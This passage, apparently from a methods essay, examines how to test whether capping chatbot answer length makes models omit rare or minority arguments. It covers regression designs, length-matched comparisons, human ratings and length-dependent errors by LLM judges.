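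The labels are likely to be related, because a familiar argument usually takes fewer words than an unfamiliar one. The list therefore needs arguments of all four kinds: common and short, common and long, rare and short, and rare and long. The table gives invented inclusion rates for answers with no cap and with a 50-word cap.

| Type of argument | No cap | 50-word cap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
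| Common and short | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| Common and long | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| Rare and short | 30% | 20% | 67% |
| Rare and long | 15% | 5% | 33% |

In this example, the loss depends only on an argument's length, so rare arguments keep the same share of their original rate as common ones of similar length. But if the list contains eight short and two long common arguments, and two short and eight long rare ones, the average rate falls from 84% to 52% for the common arguments and from 18% to 8% for the rare ones. The common arguments keep 62% of their original rate, and the rare ones keep 44%. A researcher who ignored length would wrongly conclude that models drop arguments because they are rare.

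A regression can separate the labels. If p is the chance that an answer includes an argument, then

ln p = a + b·C + c·(C × rare) + d·(C × long) + e·(C × multi-step)

where C is 1 for answers with the cap and 0 for those without, the labels are also 1 or 0, and a has its own value for each argument. The share that a common, short, one-step argument keeps is e<sup>b</sup> (here e is the mathematical constant, not the coefficient for steps). Being rare multiplies that share by e<sup>c</sup>, so c = 0 means that brevity treats rare and common arguments alike. In the invented table, c is zero and e<sup>d</sup> is one half. The formula uses ln p and not log-odds, so it compares proportions, as the definition of thinning requires.

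Someone could run the first test now, without collecting new answers, by adding the prevalence counts from ArgKP to Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's published data. With only five runs per condition and one-line key points, this would test the majority suspicion roughly and couldn't test the suspicion about steps.

#### Comparing answers of the same length

Models undershoot their word caps by different amounts. With a cap of 200 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 190 words and Grok 4 averaged only 107. Comparing them at that cap would confuse differences in the arguments they present with differences in length. Grok's 107-word answers are better compared with Claude's answers under the 100-word cap, which averaged 94 words.

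Sorting all the answers by realised length would mix the effect of length with the effect of the question, because a model probably writes more on questions where it has more arguments to offer. Researchers can avoid this by comparing answers to the same question and using the caps to vary their length. They should also report the results by cap, since that shows what happens when a user or company asks for brevity.

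#### Asking people as well

OvertonBench could be adapted to test length with human ratings. Each participant currently rates eight models' answers to a question, but could instead rate answers from two models at four lengths. If shortening answers affects minorities worse than the majority, their ratings should fall further as the answers get shorter. The benchmark's cut-off would count a fall from 4.05 to 3.95 as the loss of a whole viewpoint, so average ratings would be a better outcome measure.

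Three people are too few to represent a minority, but a study of the same size could use fewer questions. With 1,208 participants and six questions instead of 60, about 600 people would answer each question, and a view held by 5% would have about 30 supporters.

### Errors that look like a length effect

An LLM judge's errors may depend on answer length. Many judges are biased toward longer answers when rating quality, and asking only whether an argument is present reduces this bias. But a 400-word answer is more likely than a 50-word one to contain a point that resembles a listed argument, which the judge may wrongly count as a match.

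Suppose the judge wrongly finds an argument in 10% of the long answers that lack it and 2% of the short ones that lack it. In the earlier example of pure thinning, the majority argument's measured rate would fall from 91% in long answers to 61% in short ones, so it would keep 67% of its rate, which is correct. The minority argument's measured rate would fall from 37% to 22%, so it would appear to keep only 58%. The judge's errors would create an apparent bias against minority arguments, because false matches make up a larger share of the minority argument's measured rate.

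The replication of the newspaper's test had this problem. Its author used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as judges, and they disagreed mostly about answers written without the word limit. Fable 5 sometimes marked these answers as containing both sides even when they gave little credence to the right-leaning ideas they discussed. If Fable 5 had been the only judge, removing the limit would have seemed to restore more balance than it did under the stricter standard.

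Human checks should therefore cover every length separately. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan included all their lengths in the sample that people checked, but they reported agreement by verdict, not by length. Researchers could also cut long answers into passages of about 50 words so the judge always reads about the same amount of text, though this could split an argument with several steps.

Judges that predict human ratings also need checking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how well an answer represented each participant. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, hardly better than the 0.70 error from simply averaging the same person's ratings of the other models. It ranked the models much as people did, but it overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage by 0.10, which is large relative to the range of human scores on those questions (0.22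 to 0.36). Nobody has tested whether its errors depend on answer length.

An incomplete list of arguments can hide a length effect. ArgKP has at most 11 key points on any topic. If long answers contain unusual arguments that aren't on the list, the experiment won't detect when short answers omit them. Adding arguments from online discussions and from members of minority groups would help. Researchers could also collect arguments from models' long answers, but they should then discard those answers and generate new ones for the test. Otherwise every argument from that source would be guaranteed to appear in at least one long answer, which would exaggerate the difference between long and short answers.

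### What length-controlled leaderboards offer

Leaderboards that rank chatbots have a related problem, because a model can win comparisons by writing more. AlpacaEval, on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model, introduced a length-controlled score in 2024. In simplified form, it fits the equation

log-odds of winning = difference in quality + effect of the difference in length + effect of the request

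and then recalculates each model's win rate with the length effect set to zero. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and 0.30 of that comes from its longer answers. Without the length effect, it would have 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%.

Adjusting for length could also make coverage benchmarks fairer. OvertonBench adjusts its scores for the difficulty of each question. If it also adjusted for word count, the scores would show which models cover more viewpoints at the same length.

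A length-controlled score, though, removes the effect researchers need to measure to learn whether brevity causes bias. They need to estimate and report that effect, along with how it differs between kinds of argument. The correction also discounts any advantage of longer answers, even if the extra words contain the minority's best argument. And it relies on naturally occurring differences in length, whereas randomly ordered requests with set length caps make it clearer whether length caused a difference.

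### The laboratories' own tests

Companies also test their models for political bias. OpenAI's test counts the omission of legitimate viewpoints as bias, so in principle it could detect arguments that a model leaves out to keep its answer short. The test deliberately varies the topic of its questions, from explicit policy to cultural matters that seem apolitical. It also varies their tone, with a separate set of emotionally charged questions to make the test harder. To show an effect of length, it would also have to ask the same questions with different word limits.

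Anthropic's published test of even-handedness compares Claude's answers to pairs of requests for the same help, written from opposing political perspectives. The comparison is fairer because both answers come from a model with the same length default. But if brevity removed caveats and opposing arguments equally from both answers, the comparison would not reveal the loss. Correcting for length could also hide a bias, since writing 400 words for one side and 150 for the other is itself unequal treatment.

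The companies' replies to the newspaper show why answer length matters in a test. According to Schaul, Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the findings. Anthropic said that the test did not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude generally has more space for context when it discusses politics. The replication supports Anthropic, since Claude's answers were much more balanced without the limit. But Anthropic has since told Claude to keep its answers in the chat apps brief, and users can always ask for a sentence or two. Testing at three word limits could reuse the companies' existing questions, but it would triple the number of answers to score.
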